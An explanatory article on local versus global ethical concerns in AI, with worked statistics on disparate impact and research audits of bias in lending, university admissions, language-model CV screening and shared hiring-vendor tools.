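# Local and global ethical concerns in AI: how they differ in scale and who should govern them

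## What makes an ethical concern about AI local or global

An ethical concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is local or global depending on how many people it reaches at once. If a college rejects capable applicants because its computer model marks down people from certain neighbourhoods for no good reason, the concern is local because the wrong falls on those applicants. Training and running AI models also takes electricity, some of it from power stations that burn coal or gas. Their greenhouse gases are a global concern because they warm the whole planet, including countries where hardly anyone uses AI. The distinction helps show how large a problem is and which body, from a city council to an international organisation, could do anything about it.

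### Tamburrini's definitions

Guglielmo Tamburrini (2022) gives the fullest account of the distinction in *The AI Carbon Footprint and Responsibilities of AI Scientists*. He calls an issue local when, "at each given point in time", an AI system raises concerns about the good and fundamental rights of only a limited fraction of people. He calls it global when the good and fundamental rights of most people, and possibly everyone, are at stake "at least at some given point in time".

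His main local example is biased admissions software, which can wrong the applicants who lose a place and give other prospective applicants reason to worry about their life plans. Decisions on bank loans, hiring, promotion, migration, asylum and unemployment benefits belong in the same class. His global examples are pandemics, the thinning of the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. On pandemics, he notes that by December 2021 only Nauru, Turkmenistan, Tuvalu and North Korea had reported no cases of Covid-19.

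An issue is global if, at some moment, it touches the welfare or rights of more than half of the people then living, and local if it never does. (Tamburrini attaches no number to "most"; more than half is the ordinary reading.) Shares from different moments are not added together, so admissions software could judge a very large number of people over fifty years and remain a local concern, because each year's intake is small. A global issue can also end. Chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial gases behind ozone loss, might have stripped everyone of protection from ultraviolet light, but international efforts to cut their use from the 1980s onward appear to have curbed that threat.

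An issue can affect people before any harm occurs. Nuclear war counts as global, although no nuclear world war has broken out, because the arsenals already threaten everyone. But if exposure were enough, hiring algorithms would be a global issue too, since nearly every adult might one day encounter one. Tamburrini's examples make better sense if the count covers the people whom one event, or one state of the world, would affect together. A nuclear war would affect most people at once, which no hiring decision could do.

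*Digital Humanism and Global Issues in AI Ethics* (Tamburrini, 2021) tied global issues to humankind as a whole and to each of its members, whatever their position or origin. It described local issues as "selectively affecting designated groups of stakeholders", and its examples included insurance premiums and parole rulings. "Each member" is a stricter test than Tamburrini's later test of "most" people, yet his 2021 list of global issues was longer and included world hunger and the protection of democracy. Hunger afflicts a minority of people at any one time, so it would be local under the later test. His lecture slides *AI and global ethical issues* (2022) again required an effect on all human beings at the same time, a test that even Covid-19 barely met. The version with "most" is easier to apply. It makes a local concern an ethical issue that affects the welfare or rights of a limited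 part of humanity at a given time, and a global concern one that affects those of most or all people at some given time.

Tamburrini also observed that the AI ethics agenda had been mostly local. He cited broad guidance documents and review articles, above all the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which classed the use of AI in education, employment, border control and access to public benefits as high-risk. He argued that even the debate over autonomous weapons had mostly dealt with the victims of particular attacks. This seems a fair description of the documents he cited, but a separate literature had taken up global dangers much earlier. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over people, among the things that might end human life.

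### What a headcount leaves out

Counting people at one moment does not measure severity, likelihood, distance in time or geographical spread.

Bostrom gives the clearest account of severity because he separates the size of the group at risk from the intensity of the harm. Genocide is his example of a risk that is local but terminal for its victims. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) presents a later version of his scheme, which includes warming of 0.01 °C, a change that would affect everyone on Earth without anyone noticing.

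Bostrom's third axis is likelihood, which can be very low even when a risk would affect everyone. At the time of the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The concern was global, but physicists now know that the outcome was impossible.

Official definitions combine these quantities in other ways. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's website, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, without mentioning how many people suffer it. The United Nations' principles on business and human rights include the number of people as part of severity. Their commentary, reproduced in Shift's *PILLAR 2*, judges severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character", where "scale" means gravity and "scope" means the number of people. Readers comparing documents should therefore check which quantity a word like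 "large-scale" refers to.

A global concern can also be immediate, as Covid-19 was. The scope axis in Bostrom's later scheme runs from personal, local and global effects to effects on many generations. *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, criticises this kind of axis for mixing space with time. Tamburrini's count avoids this objection because it covers a single moment. It therefore excludes people not yet born, although he names future generations among those whom climate change affects.

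Geographical spread is the easiest of the four to confuse with scale. If an airline recruits pilots from sixty countries with one biased screening tool, the concern is still local, because its few thousand applicants are a tiny part of humanity. Bostrom allows for this by letting "local" mean either a region or a distinct group.

### Why local concerns depend on context

People also call local concerns context-bound. For example, nobody can tell whether an AI system rejected someone unfairly without knowing what the decision was for, which law applied and what had happened in that place before.

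At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, a member of staff wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview, and by 1982 it did all the initial selection. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that the program inferred race from surname and place of birth, and that it lowered the chances of women and people from racial minorities whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview solely because of their sex or race.

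Whether it is fair to use information about an applicant's origin depends partly on the purpose. Doctors need good English, but Lowry and Macpherson argued that a foreign surname was no help in judging it, because everybody who applied on the national form would have had a good command of the language. Using surnames to select students was therefore unfair. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated, still recommended adding a question about racial origin to the form, so that schools could check whether minority applicants were getting places.

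The law mattered too. Britain's Race Relations Act empowered the commission to serve a formal notice on the school. The commission found discrimination but chose not to serve a notice. According to Hansard, the record of the UK parliament, the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures.

History can also make a concern local. The programmer at St George's had studied how the admissions staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores showed a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings, so it reproduced a bias that was already there. Yet St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. An outsider who compared only those percentages would have suspected the wrong school, or at least missed St George's.

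Lee, Duraković and Yeralan (2025), in *AI ethics*, argue in general terms that numerical tests of fairness often rest on contested assumptions about what is right, and that a system that passes them can still do harm by reinforcing existing inequities. Their framework also puts the extent of a system's impact and the scope of its governance on separate axes, which is sensible because a local concern is not necessarily a matter for local government.

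A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, has the same effect on the climate whether it is emitted in Texas or Bavaria. Context matters only in deciding who ought to cut emissions, and by how much.

### Near-term and long-term, ethics and safety

Two older divisions in the field resemble the local-global one. The first separates near-term from long-term issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that these labels conflate four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its impacts are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Only extremity is close to the local-global distinction, and even it can mix the number of people affected with the severity of the harm.

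The distinction between local and global concerns does not match the one between near-term and long-term concerns. Data centre emissions come from present technology but are a global concern. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, which would make them a local concern with very long-term effects.

At least one argument about AI has failed because it confused when a danger might arrive with how large it would be. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings about the size of the danger from superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never assumed it was imminent.

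The other division is between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", two research communities with their own venues. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety researchers as treating the problem as one of control and ethics researchers as treating it as one of justice. This division does not match the one between local and global concerns. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Only the safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk, but concerns about climate and environmental inequity appeared mostly in the ethics papers. Safety researchers also study technical bugs, which may harm only the users of one product.

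These papers represent only two communities and leave out much other work, such as research on data centres in energy journals, but they still show that global concerns appear in both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as not engaging in substance with the other field, so someone who reads only one of the two literatures will probably miss some of the global concerns.

### Individual and societal-scale harm

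Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, make a distinction closer to Tamburrini's, between harm to individuals and harm to an entire society. They find a similar distinction in a draft framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which lists harm to individuals separately from harm to society and to systems such as global supply chains. Harms to individuals and groups also count as societal-scale once they are "sufficiently widespread", though Critch and Russell set no threshold for this.

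The two schemes can classify harm to a society differently, because a society can be a single country. In the "flash crash" of 2010, stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. Critch and Russell treat the crash as societal harm. Tamburrini's scheme would probably class it as local, because most people in the world would not have felt it.

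In one of their fictional stories, employers screen applicants with an algorithm that predicts who will be arrested. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, some turn to theft, and the police, who use the same algorithm, arrest more of them. The algorithm then uses those arrests to make its next predictions. Each rejection harms one person, but together the rejections push a whole group out of economic life. That group is still only part of humanity, so the concern could be both societal in scale and local.

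Critch and Russell use a decision tree to sort societal-scale harms by accountability. The first question is whether any unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. If none is, the harm comes from diffused responsibility, as in the flash crash. If there is such a group, the next questions are whether it expected a major impact, whether it foresaw a substantial risk, whether it intended harm and whether it acted for a state. The answers, which don't depend on how many people are affected, distinguish an honest mistake from wilful indifference, and both from the use of AI as a weapon.

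### Who builds the tool and who uses it

For a decision about a loan or a job, accountability usually starts with two roles. The developer builds an AI model or tool, and the deployer is the organisation, such as a bank, university or employer, that uses it on people. The European Commission's text of the AI Act also uses "deployer", but it uses "provider" for roughly the developer's role. St George's filled both roles. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is only the deployer and may know little about how the tool works.

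An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or materially influences, for example by scoring or ranking. The phrase "materially influence" appears in a Colorado law that the governor signed in May 2026. The law covers decisions in employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services (National Law Review, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026). Developers will have to tell deployers about a tool's intended uses and the types of data behind it (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*). The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Under this definition, the St George's program made automated decisions because its score determined who got an interview, even though people conducted the interviews.

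A general-purpose model is an AI model with many possible uses, including some its developer did not plan. The same model might rank job applicants for an employer and search for weaknesses in military software for another user. "Local" and "global" therefore describe the concern that a particular use raises, not the model itself.

Anyone who has to deal with such a concern can take the work in this order:

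1. Sort the concern by the share of humanity it affects at one time.
2. Measure it in units that fit, such as rejection rates for a lender's model or tonnes of carbon dioxide for a data centre.
3. Compare it with other concerns, bringing in the severity, likelihood and timing that the sorting ignored.
4. Choose the level of government that should handle it.
5. Apply the rules that already exist at that level. An older statute may cover a new tool, as the Race Relations Act covered the program at St George's.
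6. Connect the levels, because a developer in one country can supply deployers in many others.

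## Measuring discrimination in loan, admissions and hiring decisions

To measure a local concern such as biased lending, an auditor starts with who applied to the lender, who got a loan and, where known, who repaid. Choosing what to compare is harder than the arithmetic, because a tool can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. Recent audits have found gaps that favour minority applicants as well as gaps that hurt them.

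### How a model comes to discriminate

Developers usually build a scoring model from records of past cases. Each record has a label, the outcome the model should learn to predict, and training fits the model to patterns that connect applicants' details with that label. If the label is an earlier human decision, any prejudice behind the decision goes into the model too, as it did when the program at St George's copied the admissions staff. A more recent case is GRADE, a tool that the University of Texas at Austin used for years to rank graduate applicants, then abandoned in 2020 amid widespread concern that it reinforced historical biases (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024, *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*). A lender can often use a better label, namely whether past borrowers repaid.

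A model can discriminate even when race and sex are left out of the records, because other details can stand in for them. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives the example of a college whose model uses each applicant's high school. The school is an imperfect guide to race for most applicants, but it reveals race exactly for the 0.25% who went to segregated schools. Because the college has a fixed number of places, whatever the model does with that information also changes everyone else's chances. If other variables, such as test scores and grades, could serve the college's purpose equally well, there is little legal justification for using the school.

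A model also tends to make more mistakes about groups on which it has few or poor records. In lending this can perpetuate itself, since a bank learns whether people repay only by lending to them. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) analyses a bank whose limits on possible losses make it reluctant to lend to minority applicants. The bank then never corrects its beliefs about how risky they are, and they keep borrowing from subprime lenders, which charge more. Universities likewise don't learn how the applicants they reject would have done. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024), a study of Danish admissions, had completion records only for admitted students. It therefore considered only policies that would admit fewer people, by leaving out some of those students.

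### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The standard American test for hiring looks only at who applied and who got through. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, set out its arithmetic, which works equally well for loans and university places:

1. Work out each group's selection rate, the number selected divided by the number who applied.
2. Divide the group's rate by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio.
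3. Compare the impact ratio with 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a lower ratio counts as a substantial gap.
4. Check whether chance could explain the gap, using a two-proportion z-test.

For the last step, call the two groups' selection rates a and b, the numbers of applicants m and n, and the selection rate of both groups together s. Then:

z = (b − a) / √[s(1 − s)(1/m + 1/n)]

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. If z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time between groups with equal chances, and statisticians call it significant.

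Suppose an employer selects 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 150 of 500 from group B. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, below four-fifths. The overall selection rate, s, is 550/1,500, or about 0.367, which makes the denominator about 0.026. Dividing the difference in selection rates, −0.10, by the denominator gives a z of about −3.8, so a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

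If a small firm selects 8 of 20 applicants from group A and 3 of 10 from group B, the rates and the ratio are the same as before, but z is only about −0.5. Selecting one more person from group B would have made the ratio exactly 1. With the same rates and mix of applicants, the gap would become significant only at about 400 applicants, which would take this firm more than thirteen years at 30 a year. A small deployer therefore cannot detect the disparity alone, even if its tool treats people just as badly as the large employer's does.

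The firm's best hope is to pool its figures with those of other firms that use the tool, which the developer may be able to do for them. But pooled figures can hide adverse impact in individual jobs, and US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they tested, although the combined figures passed.

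In large samples, the impact ratio can look acceptable even when the gap between groups is statistically significant. If a bank approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 5,700 of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.95, but z is about −4.3, so the gap of 300 approvals is almost certainly not due to chance. The ratio can also be misleadingly high when nearly everyone succeeds. Approval rates of 99% and 96% give a ratio of 0.97, even though the second group is refused four times as often.

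The four-fifths threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines deal with disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected group produces unequal results for that group, whether or not this was intended. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, called the threshold a rule of thumb and warned that passing it might not be enough. Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* notes that courts often look at statistical significance.

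The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. In October the EEOC sent the White House, for review, a rule that would withdraw their interpretive parts and is planned to take effect in January 2027 (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). The withdrawal would not by itself end employers' liability for disparate impact, which comes from the statute. The test would also still be a sensible way to look for a gap.

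### Why fairness measures conflict

Selection rates leave out what happens after the decision. A lender can follow its borrowers and see who repays, which allows other comparisons. Four quantities describe how a lending model treats a group:

- The base rate (p) is the share of applicants who would repay a loan.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of those who would repay whom the lender refuses.
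- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of those who would default whom the lender approves.

Any three of these fix the fourth. Out of N applicants, pN would repay, and the lender approves pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These good borrowers make up a share PPV of all approvals, so the number of approved applicants who default is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number who would default if they got a loan, gives:

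FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, however carefully the model is built. The only exceptions are a model that predicts perfectly and one that rejects everyone who would repay.

Suppose that 50% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B would repay. The lender's model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the results are as follows.

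| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Approved, and repay | 400 | 240 |
| Approved, and default | 100 | 60 |
| Would repay, but refused | 100 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

The model looks fair when judged by positive predictive value (PPV) or false negative rate (FNR). But its false positive rate (FPR) is more than twice as high for group A, which means it is more lenient towards that group's bad risks. Its impact ratio is 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold.

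The lender could close the gap in approvals or the gap in FPR, but only by opening another. If it approved 500 people in group B to match group A, at least 200 of them would default, because only 300 people in the group would repay. If it raised group B's FPR to 20% and left the FNR unchanged, 37% of its loans to that group would default instead of 20%. If it instead lowered group A's FPR to 8.6% and kept the PPV at 0.8, it would refuse about two-thirds of the people in group A who would have repaid.

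Different measures matter to lenders, applicants and groups. A lender will usually want the PPV to be equal across groups, because loans to each group then carry the same risk. An applicant who could repay cares about the FNR, the chance of being wrongly refused. It is harder to judge whether group A's higher FPR helps or harms its members, because someone who gets a loan and defaults has had the money but may also end up with debts and a damaged credit record. The impact ratio matters to a group as a whole because it compares the group's access to credit with that of the most favoured group.

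An auditor can calculate selection rates and PPV directly from the lender's files. FNR and FPR have to be estimated, because they depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which nobody observes. Base rates can also be hard to interpret. If a group has had to borrow on worse terms for years, its repayment rate may reflect those terms as well as its members' reliability.

### Lending: who pays more than their risk warrants

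Older studies of American mortgages mostly found gaps that hurt minority applicants. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) cites Martinez and Kirchner's 2021 finding that racial differences in 2019 approvals persisted after they allowed for applicants' finances. Algorithms had mixed effects. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reviews evidence that "fintech" lenders, which rely on algorithms, had smaller gaps in interest rates against Black and Latinx borrowers than traditional lenders did, though the gaps were still large enough to matter. It also covers a study in which switching from a traditional model to machine learning widened the disparities between groups, mainly because the new model was flexible enough to find statistical relationships that a simpler one would miss.

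Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, got a different result when they studied 79,251 personal loans that a US fintech platform made in 2019. Software alone made every approval and pricing decision. The researchers had all the variables that went into the lender's risk model, which outsiders rarely see. US law bars lenders from collecting the race of applicants for such loans, so the platform estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, and estimated gender from first names.

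Researchers have tested for discrimination in lending by comparing profits, an idea that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets interest rates that match each borrower's risk, loans to every group should earn about the same return. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender charged that group too much. Default rates are a worse guide, because a lender might treat all applicants alike by approving everyone with a default risk below 10%, and still see fewer defaults in a group with more very safe borrowers.

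Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The platform had therefore undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women relative to their actual risk, though Black borrowers could still have paid the same rates as other groups or higher ones.

Coots and colleagues then looked for explanations other than discrimination. The lender wanted a higher return from riskier borrowers, as a cautious lender may, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so caution should have made their loans more profitable. The gaps also remained in a simulation in which every applicant accepted the first offer, so differences in how people shop for loans probably did not cause them.

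The most likely cause was the risk model. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or gender. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and gender corrected both errors but barely changed the model's overall ability to rank borrowers by risk, which rose from 0.665 to 0.667 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A lender that checked only overall accuracy would therefore have missed the errors.

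Fair-lending law forbids that correction because it would use race and gender to set prices. The correction would also have hurt some of the people the law is meant to protect. Approvals for Black applicants would have fallen by 3 percentage points and their average interest rate would have risen by 0.8 points, while women's approvals would have risen by 1.5 points. A lender in this position has to choose between ignoring a borrower's group and charging equally risky borrowers the same price.

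The audit covers one lender and tests its prices rather than its refusals. A lender that rejected minority applicants at random and charged the rest fairly would pass the audit. But Coots and colleagues cite research that found similar errors in ordinary credit scores, so other lenders may well have the same problem.

### Admissions: a changed ranking and an unmoved committee

University admissions offices have used models mainly to decide which files to read first. Lee, Harvey and colleagues studied one such model at a highly selective, engineering-focused American university. They trained it on three years of the university's decisions and tested it on the 15,540 applicants from 2022–23. The 20% of applicants with the highest scores formed a "top" pool for early reading.

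In 2023 the US Supreme Court banned the use of race in admissions, so the researchers removed race from the model and compared the pools with and without it. Applicants from underrepresented minorities, who were 16% of all applicants, fell from 53% to 20% of the pool. The pool's average test score rose only slightly, from the 97.0th percentile to the 97.8th, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT, a common entrance test.

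They also retrained the model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same data. The top pool holds 20% of applicants, but only 9% landed in it almost every time. For 31% of applicants, the outcome depended on which resample was used, and this figure rose to 42% when they removed race from the model. Comparisons between groups miss this kind of unfairness because the effects of random sampling can even out across a group while still determining an individual applicant's outcome.

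Such luck may matter less if people make the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment at the same university, in which each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle carried a score from one of two models, chosen at random. The models were about equally accurate, but they placed 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers did not know which model had produced the score they saw.

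Where the models disagreed, showing the officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically different from zero. The officers seem to have treated the score as one input among many. But the margin of error includes an effect of about one percentage point, and only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a real effect could have gone undetected. Because both models included race and ethnicity, the experiment also cannot show how the officers would have responded to a ranking without race, which would probably have put far fewer applicants from underrepresented minorities near the top.

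Language models, AI models trained on large amounts of text, behave differently again when they make the decision themselves. In *Rich Dad, Poor Lad*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) used about five million prompts to have four open models judge 30,000 invented but realistic applicants to 60 American colleges. Among applicants with the same academic record, the models favoured poorer ones. When the prompt gave no exact acceptance rate, eligibility for a fee waiver, a sign of low income, multiplied the odds of admission by 1.9 to 5.9 in three of the models. The fourth, Llama, rejected nearly everyone. Yet applicants from richer postcodes and private schools also had a slight advantage. The models seem to have compensated for hardship when a profile stated it openly, but not when they had to infer it.

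### Hiring: language models that screen CVs

Researchers test employers for bias by sending out matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applications with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names from employers in Boston and Chicago. A later experiment at 108 of the largest US companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran the same test on 14 language models.

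Researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Each model played a hiring manager and considered one candidate at a time, answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. It gave different answers within 1,396 of the pairs, and favoured the White-sounding name in 953 of them. No later model significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released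 in March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training, when developers teach a model that can already predict text how to respond to people. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so there is little evidence that earlier models generally favoured White applicants. The later results are stronger because they cover models from eight companies. The researchers consider a gap in either direction unfair, which seems right because the candidates in each pair had the same qualifications.

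The two candidates in a pair were also the same age, so the study could not detect bias against older people. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested for this bias by having ten open models, each before and after post-training, choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The study varied one candidate's name to signal race and gender, and the graduation date to signal an age under 35 or over 45.

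The models again tended to prefer Black and female candidates, but they also preferred younger ones. Post-training made them 3.6% less likely to call back an older candidate, with a drop in eight of the ten models. IBM's Granite 4 had no age gap before post-training and a 10% gap afterward. An employer that checked such a model only for race and gender bias could easily miss its largest bias.

Other work still finds bias against women and minorities. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six open models act as recruiters and varied the wording of the job advertisement. Assertive, "agentic" language lowered female candidates' scores, and cooperative language partly reversed the drop. Wording that hinted at who would not fit in greatly lowered non-White candidates' scores. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's demographic group.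 Since few American CVs state race, the effect may well be smaller in ordinary screening.

These findings can all be true because the studies used different models and prompts and signalled group membership in different ways. An employer therefore cannot rely on a published result for "AI hiring tools" in general. It needs a test of the exact model it uses, with its own instructions and job advertisements, and a new test when the developer updates the model.

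### What can justify a gap

Nothing could justify a gap in these CV tests, because the researchers kept the candidates' qualifications the same. Real applicants differ in many ways, so a low impact ratio may have a good explanation. Which explanations are good depends on the purpose of the decision.

American courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a reason for unequal lending outcomes, according to Coots and colleagues. A lender might profit by charging one group more because its members are less likely to look elsewhere, but courts have rejected such appeals to "market forces". Repayment records can therefore settle much of the argument over whether a disparity in lending is justified.

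An employer has to show that a selection procedure with an adverse impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A typing test may be fair for hiring typists but unfair for hiring warehouse workers, even if its impact ratio is the same for both jobs. Hiring has no exact counterpart to loan repayment, because good performance means something different in each job and the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

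Universities have the widest choice of criteria. Lee, Alvero and colleagues point out that selective American colleges put together a class to serve several goals, some of which compete, rather than ranking applicants by a single notion of merit. No later outcome can therefore prove a decision right. The Danish study used a narrower criterion, ranking applicants by their predicted chance of completing the degree. This was more accurate than the existing rankings, and it gave the universities an outcome they could check, much as a bank checks repayment. It also gave applicants a reason to adjust what they reported about themselves to raise their scores.

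## When many employers use the same screening tool

The program at St George's could shut an applicant out of only one medical school. Most employers today don't write their own screening tools, and many buy from the same few vendors. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 one vendor, HireVue, served more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. A fault in such a widely used tool could lead many employers to reject the same applicant.

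Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many deployers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of monoculture to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer and still lower overall welfare, because all the employers make the same mistakes.

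Systemic rejection occurs when every organization a person applies to rejects them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant who was rejected repeatedly. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

### One vendor and 156 employers

A single case can't show how common this is. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from the vendor pymetrics. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

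Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games, which are supposed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". About 42% of applications get that result. A position attracts 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter is unlikely to look at the ones the model did not recommend. The researchers therefore treat those applications as rejected.

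Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.62%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most favoured group in those positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

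Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains the discrepancy with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. On average the tool looks fair. (The summary also says that 26% of Black applicants applied to the affected positions, but that is the share of applications. The share of applicants was 30.7%.)

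When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will fail by chance. The 10.62% figure is corrected for this, and would otherwise be 17.6%. The true extent is probably larger than either figure, because only about 40% of applicants stated their race and the researchers had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 did.

### Rejected everywhere

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The 4% figure has attracted more attention, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 21 people. The 10% figure is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 applicants, roughly 3,600 of whom got no recommendation.

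Some people would fail everywhere even if employers had nothing in common. To find out how many, Bommasani and colleagues imagined replacing one person who applies to several positions with a different, randomly chosen applicant at each. If the positions recommend shares s₁, s₂, … of their applicants, the chance that all k of these strangers fail is:

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, this would come to about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. The researchers used each position's own rejection rate, so their baseline differs somewhat, but the observed rate of systemic rejection was well above it.

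The excess has two causes. Sometimes two companies used the same model, so a rejection at one guaranteed a rejection at the other. This was true of 42 models, though it affected few applicants. The more common cause was that pymetrics stored each person's gameplay and reused it for any application within 330 days, so even when employers had different models, those models assessed the applicant using the same gameplay data.

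For comparison, the researchers used the experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. They treated applications with the same name and personal traits as coming from one person. The independence baseline worked well for these data. Among "applicants" with four applications, for example, it predicted that 33.3% would hear from nobody, and 28.9% did. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening.

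That comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists had designed their CVs to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for the companies to agree on. Real applicants differ, and recruiters working independently would still turn down many of the same people. The pymetrics data therefore show that outcomes were correlated, but not how much of the correlation came from sharing a vendor.

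But the researchers could check whether the rejected applicants had chosen the wrong jobs. They asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its models, and got results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 models.

No one applies for 495 jobs in different countries and trades, so a more realistic version limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model they had really faced, an average of 145 models. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have brought the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%. Applicants in this version needed 25, and success meant only that a recruiter might read the application.

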